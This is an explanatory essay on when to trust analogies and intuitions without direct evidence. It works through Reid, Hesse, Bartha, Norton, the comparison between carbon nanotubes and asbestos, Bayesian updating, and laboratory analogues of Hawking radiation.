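# When to trust analogies and intuitions if evidence is scarce

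## What analogies and intuitions claim, and what counts as support

An analogy is a comparison between two things, or two systems of things, based on ways they seem alike. People use analogies to teach, invent and persuade, and also to draw conclusions. If one thing resembles another, and the second has some further feature, they infer that the first probably has it too. Philosophers call this an analogical argument. Such arguments matter most when nobody has yet been able to examine the thing itself. In those situations people also fall back on intuition, an experienced person's judgment that something simply seems true. Either can be right, but it is hard to tell how much to rely on it before the outcome is known.

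The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave a standard example in 1785. He noted that the other planets resemble the Earth in many ways. They circle the sun and take their light from it, several have moons, some turn on an axis and so must have day and night, and all obey the same law of gravitation. He concluded that it is "not unreasonable to think" that they too may house living creatures (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013).

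The Earth is the source here, the familiar case from which the argument starts. Another planet, say Mars, is the target, the less known case that the conclusion is about. Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has a further feature, Q.
3. So the target has Q as well, or something like Q.

An argument by analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion, and almost anything fits its form. The philosopher of science John Norton gives two examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon with the shape and motion of mountain shadows on Earth, and correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that look like the beds of seas on Earth, but it would be wrong to infer that they contain water. Both inferences go from the Earth to the Moon and use the same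 form of argument, so something else must make one good and the other bad.

### Laying the comparison out

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his 1921 work on probability, called the features that two cases share the positive analogy and the features on which they differ the negative analogy. He also kept apart what complete knowledge would reveal and what anyone knows so far. The features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target now go by the name of neutral analogy, and the predicted feature is always one of these. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, put all of this into a table with two columns in 1966. Reid's argument, with Mars as the target, looks like this:

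| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Shared | has a moon | has moons |
| Shared | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| Shared | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Differing | nearer the sun, shorter year | farther from the sun, longer year |
| Not yet known | supports life | ? |

Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations run across it and are similarities or differences between the cases. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. Reid's horizontal relations are all sound, but he gives little support for a vertical one, which would explain why a planet that has a moon and turns on its axis should therefore have life. He mentions that moons give light at night, but this is a weak reason.

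A connecting mechanism is a vertical relation that links the shared features to the predicted one. It can be a cause, a law or, in mathematics, a proof. The philosopher Paul Bartha calls it the prior association. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest table, which shows why the mechanism matters. The table compares the Earth and the Moon, and the question is whether there are humans on the Moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere, so a simple count gives one similarity and one difference. But people need air to live, and roundness does nothing to keep them alive, so the difference defeats the argument. A difference that removes something the connecting mechanism needs is called a critical disanalogy. Hesse built conditions for an acceptable argument around this idea, and Bartha built a fuller test.

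Later philosophers disagreed about Reid's argument. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive and not implausible, because he concluded so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we know very little about the properties that might matter. Their disagreement is partly about what Reid was trying to do.

### Four uses of an analogy

Teachers explain electric current by comparing it with water in a pipe. The comparison only has to make the idea easier to grasp, and the teacher can drop it where it starts to mislead, because the claims about current rest on measurements of current. The likeness extends to the equations. The voltage drop along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure drop along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. But as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, people often go on to use the water model to reason about electricity.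 Conclusions drawn this way need support that the comparison did not need as a teaching aid.

A scientist who wants a hypothesis to try can also get by with very little. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, and so they searched the spectra of light for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later gave atomic spectra an entirely different explanation. The analogy was wrong, and physicists still made discoveries against the expectations it had set up. (It can go worse than that. Researchers sometimes hold on to a barren analogy for so long that they produce data to fit it.)

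Showing that a hypothesis deserves investigation takes more. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but not strong enough evidence to replace them.

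The most demanding use is to raise the probability of the conclusion. Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability, and Reid's argument is perhaps best read as an attempt of this sort. The amount can vary enormously. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, and within the limits of the idealisation they can simply read off the answer, because the same equations govern both. Darwin, at the other end, wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and proposed to see whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. (Some scholars reject this reading of Darwin's reasoning.)

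The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping the last two uses apart, since nobody has a reliable way to translate "worth investigating" into a probability. That seems right, because an easy test of an unlikely idea can be well worth running, and someone can agree to run it without thinking the idea is likely. The difficulty arises when no test is available. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of Moche clay pots in the Peruvian Andes, and potters in Peru today use such marks to tell their own pots from other people's when they share a kiln. We can't ask the Moche potters whether their marks also showed ownership. The analogy may be the only way to find out, so the probability has to rest almost entirely on it.

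### Intuition as recognition

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning and without awareness of the cues behind it. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players and wrote computer models of human thought, held that intuition is simply the recognition of patterns stored in memory. A cue in the situation gives the person access to stored information, and that information contains the answer. A familiar example is recognising a friend without being able to list the features that made recognition possible.

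Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) cites an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. The article also describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers identified a range of cues by asking them about particular incidents. Some of these cues were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor reasoning from adults to infants would have misread those few cues, which the nurses read correctly because they remembered relevant cases.

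The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a rival account to Simon's, in which an expert grasps a situation as a whole, without analysing it into parts. *Expertise and intuition* compares the theories and finds empirical weaknesses in both men's views. The replacement it proposes is, like Simon's account, a theory of expert memory, and this reliance on memory is what matters when a case is new.

No one has a stored pattern for a truly new case. If someone still judges it at once, then on Simon's account the cues have probably brought back a pattern from other cases that look similar. The judgment then rests on an analogy whose source the person has not stated and may not know. Snap judgments can also come from a mood or a general rule, but an unstated analogy is common enough to be the first thing to suspect.

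Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities between the crisis and past events influenced their recommendations. People also tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface. In a 2015 experiment described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people had to write a persuasive analogy for a situation whose underlying structure matched a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Surface likeness still has some value, because in ordinary life it often goes along with deeper likeness. Experts also get better at recalling cases that match only in structure.

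It is therefore worth asking anyone with a strong hunch about a new case what the case reminds them of. If they can name a source, it can go into a table like Reid's. If they cannot, the remaining evidence is how their earlier hunches turned out and whether they learned in an environment regular enough to learn from, as Kahneman and Klein require.

### Terms for weighing evidence

A track record is the full list of predictions that someone has made, or that people have drawn from a method or an analogy, with how each turned out. For example, people used the analogy between the Earth and the Moon to predict that the Moon had mountains, which was right, and seas of water, which was wrong. Someone who mentions the mountains but leaves out the seas is offering a favourable anecdote rather than a track record.

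A reference class is a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, whose outcomes serve as a starting estimate for a new case. It is like an analogy with many sources, but the rule also brings in the cases that turned out differently. Choosing the rule still takes judgment. "All compounds tested for spasms" and "all compounds built like morphine" would have given Schaumann different starting estimates for the same drug.

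Direct evidence means observations of the target itself. Reid used an analogy about the planets himself, but he thought nobody should rely on analogy where more direct evidence is available. His example was the ancient anatomists, who seldom dissected human bodies and instead studied the animals they thought most like us. Modern anatomists examined human bodies and found many mistakes in the ancient accounts.

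The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

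$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The numbers in this example, based on Schaumann's mice, are invented. Suppose that 5 in 100 comparable compounds had turned out to be painkillers. That reference class gives starting odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that 80 percent of painkillers curl a mouse's tail and only 4 percent of other compounds do. The likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20, so seeing a curled tail changes the odds to 20 to 19. This one well-chosen resemblance raises the probability that the compound is a painkiller from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

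Reid's resemblances are far weaker evidence of life on other planets. Every planet circles the sun and obeys gravitation, whether or not anything lives on it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of life do not change. Twenty more features of that kind would not change them either. Such features would be some evidence if the starting estimate covered every body in the sky, including comets and stars, but they add nothing to an estimate that is already about planets.

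Support in this sense depends on the evidence a person had at the time. Keynes insisted that a failed prediction is new evidence for the next inference but does not change what the old evidence supported. A chemist who put the chance that a compound would relieve pain at 51 percent, and then found that it did not, would not have reasoned badly. But if the chemist kept giving estimates of 51 percent and was nearly always wrong, the chemist would need to explain why.

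Someone with an analogy or an intuition in front of them can work through the following questions in order.

1. Does it support its conclusion at all? For an analogy, is there a connecting mechanism, and does any difference break it?
2. If it does support the conclusion, how far should it move a belief?
3. How well have forecasts from analogies done in the past?
4. Whose intuitions deserve trust, and on what subjects?
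5. If a prediction has already failed, does the defence of the analogy yield anything new to test, or does it only explain the failure away?
6. How do the disputed analogies about artificial intelligence come out under these questions?
7. How much weight should analogies get in decisions about a dangerous new technology, when waiting for direct evidence may itself be dangerous?

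## Testing whether an analogy supports its conclusion at all

### Counting similarities

The natural way to test an analogy is to list the similarities and differences and see which list is longer. Mill came close to recommending this. He held that similarities raise the probability of the conclusion and differences lower it. If a newly found animal shares nine out of ten of its known properties with a familiar one, he reasoned, the odds are nine to one that it will share a further property.

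An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows how badly a rule like this can go wrong. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with "has the same length as" among line segments. The two relations are alike in three ways. Each holds between any item and itself. If it holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. If it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour usually turn up in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from these similarities that line segments of the same length do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule that counts similarities would still give this argument some support.

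Mill can reply that his rule left out resemblances we know to be irrelevant, and we know that the logical properties of a relation have nothing to do with where swans gather. But then we have to do the hard part, working out which features matter, before we can start counting resemblances.

There is also no agreed way to count similarities, so "nine out of ten properties" has no fixed meaning. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve particulars in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" that he studied in the laboratory. He counted "giving light" and "colour of the light" separately. He did the same with melting metals and setting fire to inflammable substances, though both might be effects of heat. Franklin could have had eight similarities or twenty without learning anything new about lightning.

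Mill described a case in which more resemblances make an analogy's conclusion less likely. The Moon is solid and nearly round, turns on its axis, and gets about as much heat and light from the sun as the Earth does. But as far as astronomers of his time could tell, it had no air, clouds or water, so any life there would have to depend on conditions quite unlike those that sustain life here. Mill concluded that every further resemblance to the Earth makes life on the Moon less likely, because it leaves fewer differences that could sustain life in some other way.

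The person making the argument also chooses which similarities to list. In December 2002 a US judge ordered Microsoft to include another company's version of the Java software with Windows, and *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) quotes from the online debate that followed. One writer asked whether every six-pack of Coke should include a can of Pepsi. Another answered that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tyres. Both comparisons fit the case in many ways, but only the Ford one included a monopoly, so the two writers were disagreeing about whether a monopoly changes what a company may do with its own product. To settle that, they would have needed an argument about why the law ever forces a company to carry a rival's goods, rather than a longer list of similarities.

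### Hesse's conditions

Hesse proposed three conditions in place of counting. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. The source and the target share some observable features.
2. In the source, a causal relation connects the shared features with the predicted one, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

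Bartha calls these a fair approximation of the ordinary norms, and they do rule out the swan argument. But each also rules out some good arguments.

The demand for observable likeness would rule out every analogy in mathematics and some of the best in physics. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere. There is also no gravitational pull inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley suggested that electrical force does the same, and he was right. The argument rests on a match between two laws and would work just as well if the objects looked nothing alike. (It is also hard to say what counts as observable. Hesse's own example was the likeness between the pitch of a sound and the colour of light, and in *The Material Theory of Induction* Norton objects that putting numbers on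 either one takes a theory of waves.)

Franklin's argument casts doubt on the causal condition. He knew that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, and he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He had no idea how any of his twelve particulars might cause that attraction, only that they went together with it in the laboratory. The prediction was still reasonable, and it turned out to be correct. Franklin nevertheless wanted it tested, and he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made."

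The objection to the third condition is that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Hesse used this condition to reject the analogy between heat and a fluid after physicists found that heat is not conserved. But a rectangle and a box also differ in ways that look essential, such as their number of dimensions, and mathematicians still reason successfully from one to the other.

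### Gentner's rule

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner looked at how the features in an analogy are connected, rather than at what the features are. Under her systematicity principle, a match is better when it takes in a large system of connected relations than when it consists of isolated points. Gentner and Smith illustrate this with a bathtub. The water rises as long as more comes in than drains out, and carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere as long as emissions exceed removal. Someone who knows that a bath empties only when the drain outpaces the tap can infer that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. Adding bubble bath to the tub supports no inference about the atmosphere, because the bubble bath has no connection with the system of flows.

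Gentner's rule is a good description of how people reason. In a 1991 experiment by Clement and Gentner, people were more likely to carry a fact over to the target when it was linked to other facts that the two cases shared. But a deep match can still support the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and one scientist has argued by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than ancient Mars does. By Gentner's rule, the analogy should therefore give more support to life on Mars today. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy should give more support to life on ancient Mars. The rule gets this wrong because it counts a matching cause as support even when that cause makes the conclusion less likely.

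Achinstein's swans match in structure too. In *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), he took the view that sameness of form is usually not enough, and that the analogies scientists actually use depend heavily on physical similarities.

### Bartha's test

Before comparing the two cases, Bartha asks why the source has the predicted feature. The test then goes as follows.

1. State the connecting mechanism in the source. Besides causes and proofs, Bartha accepts explanations, functions and reliable correlations, so Franklin's argument is allowed in.
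2. List everything that the mechanism needs. Bartha calls these the critical factors.
3. Look for each factor in the target. The argument passes if at least one of them is known to be present and none is known to be absent.

Similarities and differences count only if they are on the list. If nobody has checked whether the target has a listed factor, the argument passes for now. Passing shows only that the conclusion is worth investigating, not how probable it is.

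Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, runs the test on an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Is the cube, likewise, the box with the largest volume for a given surface area? (Bartha's 2020 version fixes the perimeter of the box instead. The answer is the same if that means the total length of its edges.)

Here the connecting mechanism is a proof. Call the sides of the rectangle *x* and *y*. If the perimeter is fixed, then *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*, and the area is

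$$A = xy = x(c - x)$$

The slope of this function is *c* − 2*x*. It reaches zero when *x* = *c*/2, which is where the area is largest. Then *y* = *c*/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The proof needs formulas for area and perimeter, a constant perimeter, and a theorem for finding the maximum of a function of one variable. For boxes, the counterparts are formulas for volume and surface area, a constant surface area, and a similar theorem for functions of two variables. None of the proof's requirements is known to lack a counterpart, so the conjecture about cubes passes the test.

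Anyone who wants certainty can go on and prove it. Call the edges *x*, *y* and *z*, and let *s* be half the surface area, so that *xy* + *yz* + *zx* = *s*. Solving for *z* gives the volume as

$$V = \frac{xy(s - xy)}{x + y}$$

The slopes in both directions are zero when *s* = *x*² + 2*xy* and *s* = *y*² + 2*xy*. Together these equations give *x* = *y*, and *z* then has the same value, so the best box is indeed a cube.

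Suppose the box has no lid. It still has formulas for volume and surface, and the same theorem still applies, so the analogy might pass a quick check. But the proof for rectangles also relied on the perimeter counting both sides equally, which is easy to overlook. The surface of a closed box counts all three dimensions equally, but the surface of a lidless box doesn't, because it includes a bottom but no top. This is a critical disanalogy, and the best lidless box is only half as tall as it is wide. Most of the skill in using the test goes into the second step. Here, the test gives the right answer only if someone has noticed that the symmetry belongs on the list.

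Bartha also argues that passing the test should count for something. If you had once known no more about rectangles than you now know about boxes, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the square, because it turned out to be the answer. You are in the same position with boxes today in every respect that matters to the proof, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the cube. This argument seems sound, but it shows only that the cube deserves consideration, and many ideas that deserved consideration have turned out to be false.

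### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

Norton doubts that any general procedure can separate good analogies from bad ones. A valid rule of deductive logic works whatever the subject, but rules for analogy need vague clauses to exclude bad analogies. When philosophers try to make a clause precise, they need further clauses. Bartha's test, for instance, relies on the user to recognise a genuine cause or a good explanation, and there is no general rule for doing that either.

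He also thinks that the usual warnings about false analogies come too late to help. Sound and water waves travel through a medium. Nineteenth-century physicists had excellent evidence that light is a wave, so they inferred that it must also have a medium, which they called the ether. The connecting mechanism seemed very solid, since a wave seems to need something to oscillate. The idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity, but a physicist in 1850 who had carefully followed Bartha's steps would probably have accepted the analogy.

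Norton instead looks for a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. He thinks this fact supports the conclusion, rather than the resemblance. In Galileo's argument from shadows to mountains on the Moon, the fact is that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way on the Earth and the Moon. Galileo could then work out the height of the mountains from how far ahead of the advancing sunlight their peaks lit up, and the highest came to about four miles. He did not really need to compare the Moon with the Earth. Norton suggests that a head turning in lamplight would have worked as well, because the tip of the nose catches the light first.

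In the 1930s physicists began comparing the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Both consist of many particles that cling together, and both seem to have something like surface tension. In their treatise on nuclear physics, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences. For example, quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus, while the molecules in a drop follow classical physics. They then tested the analogy by deriving what the drop model predicts and comparing it with measurements, rather than by weighing the similarities against the differences. The model placed the energy levels of nuclei too far apart, but it did well on fission, the splitting of a nucleus. It predicts that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of particles, reaches about 42. The figure for the most common form of uranium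 is about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why it can split. Whether a nucleus is like a drop therefore depends on what one wants to predict.

Bartha agrees with much of this. He replies that he meant his test as a guide for a discussion between an analogy's advocate and a polite but sceptical critic, not as a logic, and he doubts that a simple universal rule exists. His main complaint is that people often find Norton's covering fact only at the end of an inquiry. For example, mathematicians found the general theorem that covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions after they had noticed the analogy.

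Archaeology has harder cases. Among the San people of southern Africa, certain images stand for religious ideas and hallucinogenic experiences. Archaeologists have used this to interpret similar images painted by San ancestors some 3,000 years ago, and also European cave art that is at least 20,000 years old. A general claim that people use such images in this way would be far too broad, and nobody has found a narrower one that clearly includes the European caves. On Norton's account, then, the argument has no support. Bartha thinks this is too harsh on a respectable line of research, and adds that Norton gives no advice on how to find the covering fact in the first place. But he concedes that nearly every analogy that eventually succeeds turns out to have one.

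Norton and Bartha mostly agree on how to judge an analogy. Both would ignore the overall resemblance and ask what produces the feature in the source. Their answers differ when nobody knows whether the same process operates in the target. Norton would say that the conclusion has no support until somebody finds out, while Bartha would say that it deserves investigation. These answers are compatible because they concern different uses of an analogy. Bartha seems right about what is worth studying, and his steps are more useful early on. But Norton's demand is better if a person wants to rely on the conclusion as though it were established. Once someone can meet that demand, the analogy is no longer needed, because the prediction then rests on a known fact about the target.

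### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a microscopic tube of carbon atoms, and a multi-walled nanotube consists of several such tubes, one inside another. By the mid-2000s companies were investing heavily in them for many products. Two analogies suggested opposite conclusions about their safety. Nanotubes are made of carbon, like graphite, and much of the industry assumed they were no more hazardous than graphite. But they are also shaped like needles, as are asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes that line the chest and abdomen.

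Bartha's test helps with this question, which counting would not settle. The usual explanation of the harm from asbestos starts with macrophages, the cells that engulf foreign particles and carry them away. A macrophage cannot enclose a fibre much longer than itself. If the fibre does not dissolve either, it stays where it is, and the continuing inflammation around it damages the tissue and can eventually lead to cancer. For this to happen, the fibres must be thin enough to get deep into the lungs, too long for the body to clear, and durable.

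In this account, composition matters only so far as it makes a fibre durable, so the comparison with graphite leaves out the fibrous shape that does the damage. Some earlier evidence supports this. Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues (2014), in *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*, note that various asbestos fibres had produced tumours when researchers injected them into the abdomens of rats, but durable dusts made of grains never had, so durability alone is evidently not enough to cause tumours.

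Nanotubes are thin, and many persist in the body, but only some are long and straight. Others are very short or curl up into tangles. The argument therefore passes the third step of the test for the long nanotubes and fails it for the others, and anyone could have worked this out before doing an experiment.

In 2008 Poland and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of long or short multi-walled nanotubes into the abdomens of ordinary mice, using the lining there as a stand-in for the lining of the chest. Other mice received long or short asbestos fibres for comparison. Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas (small clumps of immune cells) on the diaphragm, much as long asbestos did. The short nanotubes had not. This was direct evidence about nanotubes, but only about the early stages of the process, because the researchers did not follow the mice for long enough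 to see whether cancer developed.

The 2009 article *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* compares the results of other groups that were looking for tumours at about the same time. Takagi and colleagues found mesothelioma in mice, but they used 3 milligrams per animal, 60 times as much as Poland's group, and their mice had only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Sakamoto and colleagues found mesothelioma in rats 40 weeks after a much smaller injection of 240 micrograms. Muller and colleagues gave rats between 2 and 20 milligrams, waited two years and found no mesothelioma.

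Muller's result does not refute the asbestos analogy, because the nanotubes were less than a thousandth of a millimetre long, and Poland's experiment would have led anyone to expect no tumours from fibres that short. Length is a fair explanation because it was part of the proposed mechanism before Muller's result came out. Otherwise, a defender of the analogy could dismiss any negative result by finding some way in which the nanotubes were unusual.

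Takagi's group later dealt with part of the complaint about doses. In *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*, Takagi, Hirose and colleagues (2012) used the same kind of mouse and gave groups of 20 animals 300, 30 or 3 micrograms of nanotubes. The amount of mesothelioma depended on the dose. But an injection into the abdomen skips a step in the mechanism, since workers breathe fibres in, and the fibres then have to travel from the lungs to the surrounding lining.

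Later animal studies came closer to the real route. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma*, a 2021 review, describes rats that received multi-walled nanotubes through the windpipe. Sixteen percent of them developed mesothelioma around the lungs or heart after 24 to 27 months. In ordinary mice, long nanotubes injected straight into the chest cavity caused the disease in 10 to 25 percent of animals, compared with 9 percent for asbestos. (Those figures do not show that nanotubes are the more dangerous of the two in a workplace, where the amount people inhale also matters.)

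The first step still has a weak point because scientists do not fully understand how asbestos does its damage, as Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009) acknowledge in *Mesothelioma*. The list of what the mechanism needs may therefore be incomplete, and some long nanotubes could lack a necessary property that nobody has identified yet. The animal results make this less of a worry for the types tested. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Carbon Nanotubes* that one of these, a multi-walled type called MWCNT-7, acts through the same molecular pathways as asbestos.

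The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, also distinguishes between types of carbon nanotube. When it first assessed them in 2014, it classified MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans but found too little evidence to classify any of the others either way (Barbarino and Giordano, 2021, *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System*). This does not mean it found the others safe.

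## Working out how far an analogy should move a belief

Bartha's test can show that a danger, such as cancer from long carbon nanotubes, is worth investigating. A factory manager deciding whether to buy respirators would also want to know how likely the danger is. Bayes' rule can give a probability, but only if the manager can say what the new evidence is, which is hard to do with an analogy.

### The problem of old evidence

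Thomas Reid knew every fact in his argument about the planets before he put it together. Setting the facts side by side may have made a pattern easier to see, but it added no facts. For a Bayesian, evidence E supports a claim H only if it raises the probability of H above what background knowledge K already gave it:

$$P(H \mid E \text{ and } K) > P(H \mid K)$$

If E is already part of K, then "E and K" is the same as K, so the two sides are equal and E gives H no support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two more difficulties. It may be impossible to put the content of an analogy into a single statement E. And people often use analogies to argue for ideas so new that nobody has given them a probability yet, so there is no probability for the analogy to raise.

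The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects to every rule like "raise your confidence whenever you think through a good analogy, with or without new evidence", because a person who follows one will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 10 percent today. Tomorrow you plan to think about an analogy you already know, and your rule will then raise the probability to 25 percent. Today you regard 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, so a bookmaker who knows your rule buys one from you for 10 cents. Tomorrow the bookmaker sells it back to you for 25 cents, and you have lost 15 cents whether or not the claim is true. If you can foresee that you will give the claim 25 percent tomorrow without learning anything, you should give it that probability now.

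The puzzle does not arise for some analogies, because they come with a new observation. Schaumann did not know beforehand that meperidine would curl a mouse's tail. Galileo had not seen the wavy line between the bright and dark parts of the Moon until he looked through a telescope. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2022) analyses Galileo's argument in two steps. The wavy line, which resembles the edge of the sunlight in a valley at dawn, made it more probable that the Moon and the Earth are the same kind of rough body. That in turn made it more probable that the Moon has mountains. Each step is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with weak conditions. The first step, for example, only requires the line to be somewhat more likely if the two bodies are alike than if they are not.

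One view is that analogies that only rearrange what everyone knows help to set a hypothesis's starting probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a hypothesis is worth taking seriously only if it starts high enough for later observations to make it the leading hypothesis, and that analogies are one of the main ways of showing that it does. Someone who had never considered whether nanotubes cause cancer might start at 10 percent because of asbestos, rather than at one in ten thousand. Even a strict Bayesian can accept this, since Bayes' rule does not determine the starting probability. But an analogy can be used this way only for new ideas, and only once. A person who has used asbestos to arrive at 10 percent can't then count it again as evidence and move to 25 percent.

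Another answer is that people may revise a starting probability after reflection. Archaeologists often do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. The bookmaker can't exploit people who revise this way, because they follow no fixed rule that would let anyone predict the change. Unfortunately, having no rule also lets them revise by as much as they like.

A partial remedy is to imagine that you did not yet know how the source case had turned out, and to ask how probable that outcome would be if the claim about the target were true, and if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio for a fact you already knew. Both estimates will be rough, since they describe a state of mind you aren't in, but at least other people can argue with them.

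### Black holes in the laboratory

The remaining answer is to get new evidence by experimenting on the source. The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg defend this answer, and their main example is a prediction that nobody can test directly.

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot get out, and its boundary is called the event horizon. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should nevertheless give off faint heat radiation. The radiation from known black holes would be far too weak to detect against the background radiation that fills space. The calculation also relies on a theory that physicists don't expect to hold at extremely short wavelengths, and the radiation's wavelength becomes that short when traced back towards the horizon.

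In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a moving fluid can trap sound in much the same way. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) illustrates this with a loudspeaker below the drain of a bathtub. Sound from the loudspeaker cannot get past a point where the water runs down faster than sound travels through it. Under suitable conditions, sound in the fluid obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking used for light, and these equations predict a faint radiation of sound.

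The fluid is useful because Unruh's calculation has the same kind of gap as Hawking's. It treats the fluid as continuous, yet it relies on wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms, a scale at which the fluid is not continuous. If the sound radiation appears anyway, the gap did not make Unruh's prediction wrong, and perhaps it does not make Hawking's wrong either.

Physicists have since built many such systems, using water waves, very cold atoms and light, though they still argue about what some of the experiments detected. La República's *Físicos crean un agujero negro de luz en el laboratorio* (2026) describes a recent one, in which a strong pulse of light in an optical fibre created a moving barrier that a weaker pulse could not keep up with. The team counted ultraviolet photons that matched the partner particles Hawking's theory predicts beyond the horizon. They also detected,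 for the first time, a small change in the strong pulse, which showed that the radiation was taking energy from it. A real black hole would lose mass in a similar way.

Does any of this tell us about real black holes? One physicist who built such a system called the work experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, and another said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes". Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, try to settle the matter with probabilities. They use three statements:

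- M: Hawking's model is accurate for black holes.
- X: in general, the unknown physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation.
- E: the radiation appears in the laboratory.

Their first result is that E gives M no support at all unless something like X links the two systems. Matching equations are not enough, because the match could be a coincidence. If there is a link, the probability of M rises by

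$$P(M \mid E) - P(M) = \frac{P(X)\,P(\text{not } X)}{P(E)} \times \big[P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \text{not } X)\big] \times \big[P(E \mid X) - P(E \mid \text{not } X)\big]$$

The first factor is zero if we are already certain about X, since the experiment then can't change our belief about it. The second is the difference X makes to black holes, and the third is the difference it makes in the laboratory.

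This example uses partly invented figures. X starts at 50 percent, and M has a probability of 85 percent if X is true and 5 percent if it is false, so M starts at 45 percent. Each successful experiment, in a new kind of system, is 1.9 times as likely if X is true. The first success raises M to 57 percent, the second to 68, the third to 75 and the fourth to 79. Further successes could not raise M above 85 percent, because they can only make us certain of X, and Hawking's model might still fail for some other reason. Dardashti and colleagues call this levelling-off saturation. They find that, with a higher starting probability for X, three or four experiments provide most of the available support.

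They also prove that, under their assumptions, the more confident physicists already are in their model of a laboratory system, the less they learn about black holes by experimenting on it. Physicists should therefore learn more about black holes from an experiment on superfluid helium-3 than from one on a cloud of cold atoms, which they understand better.

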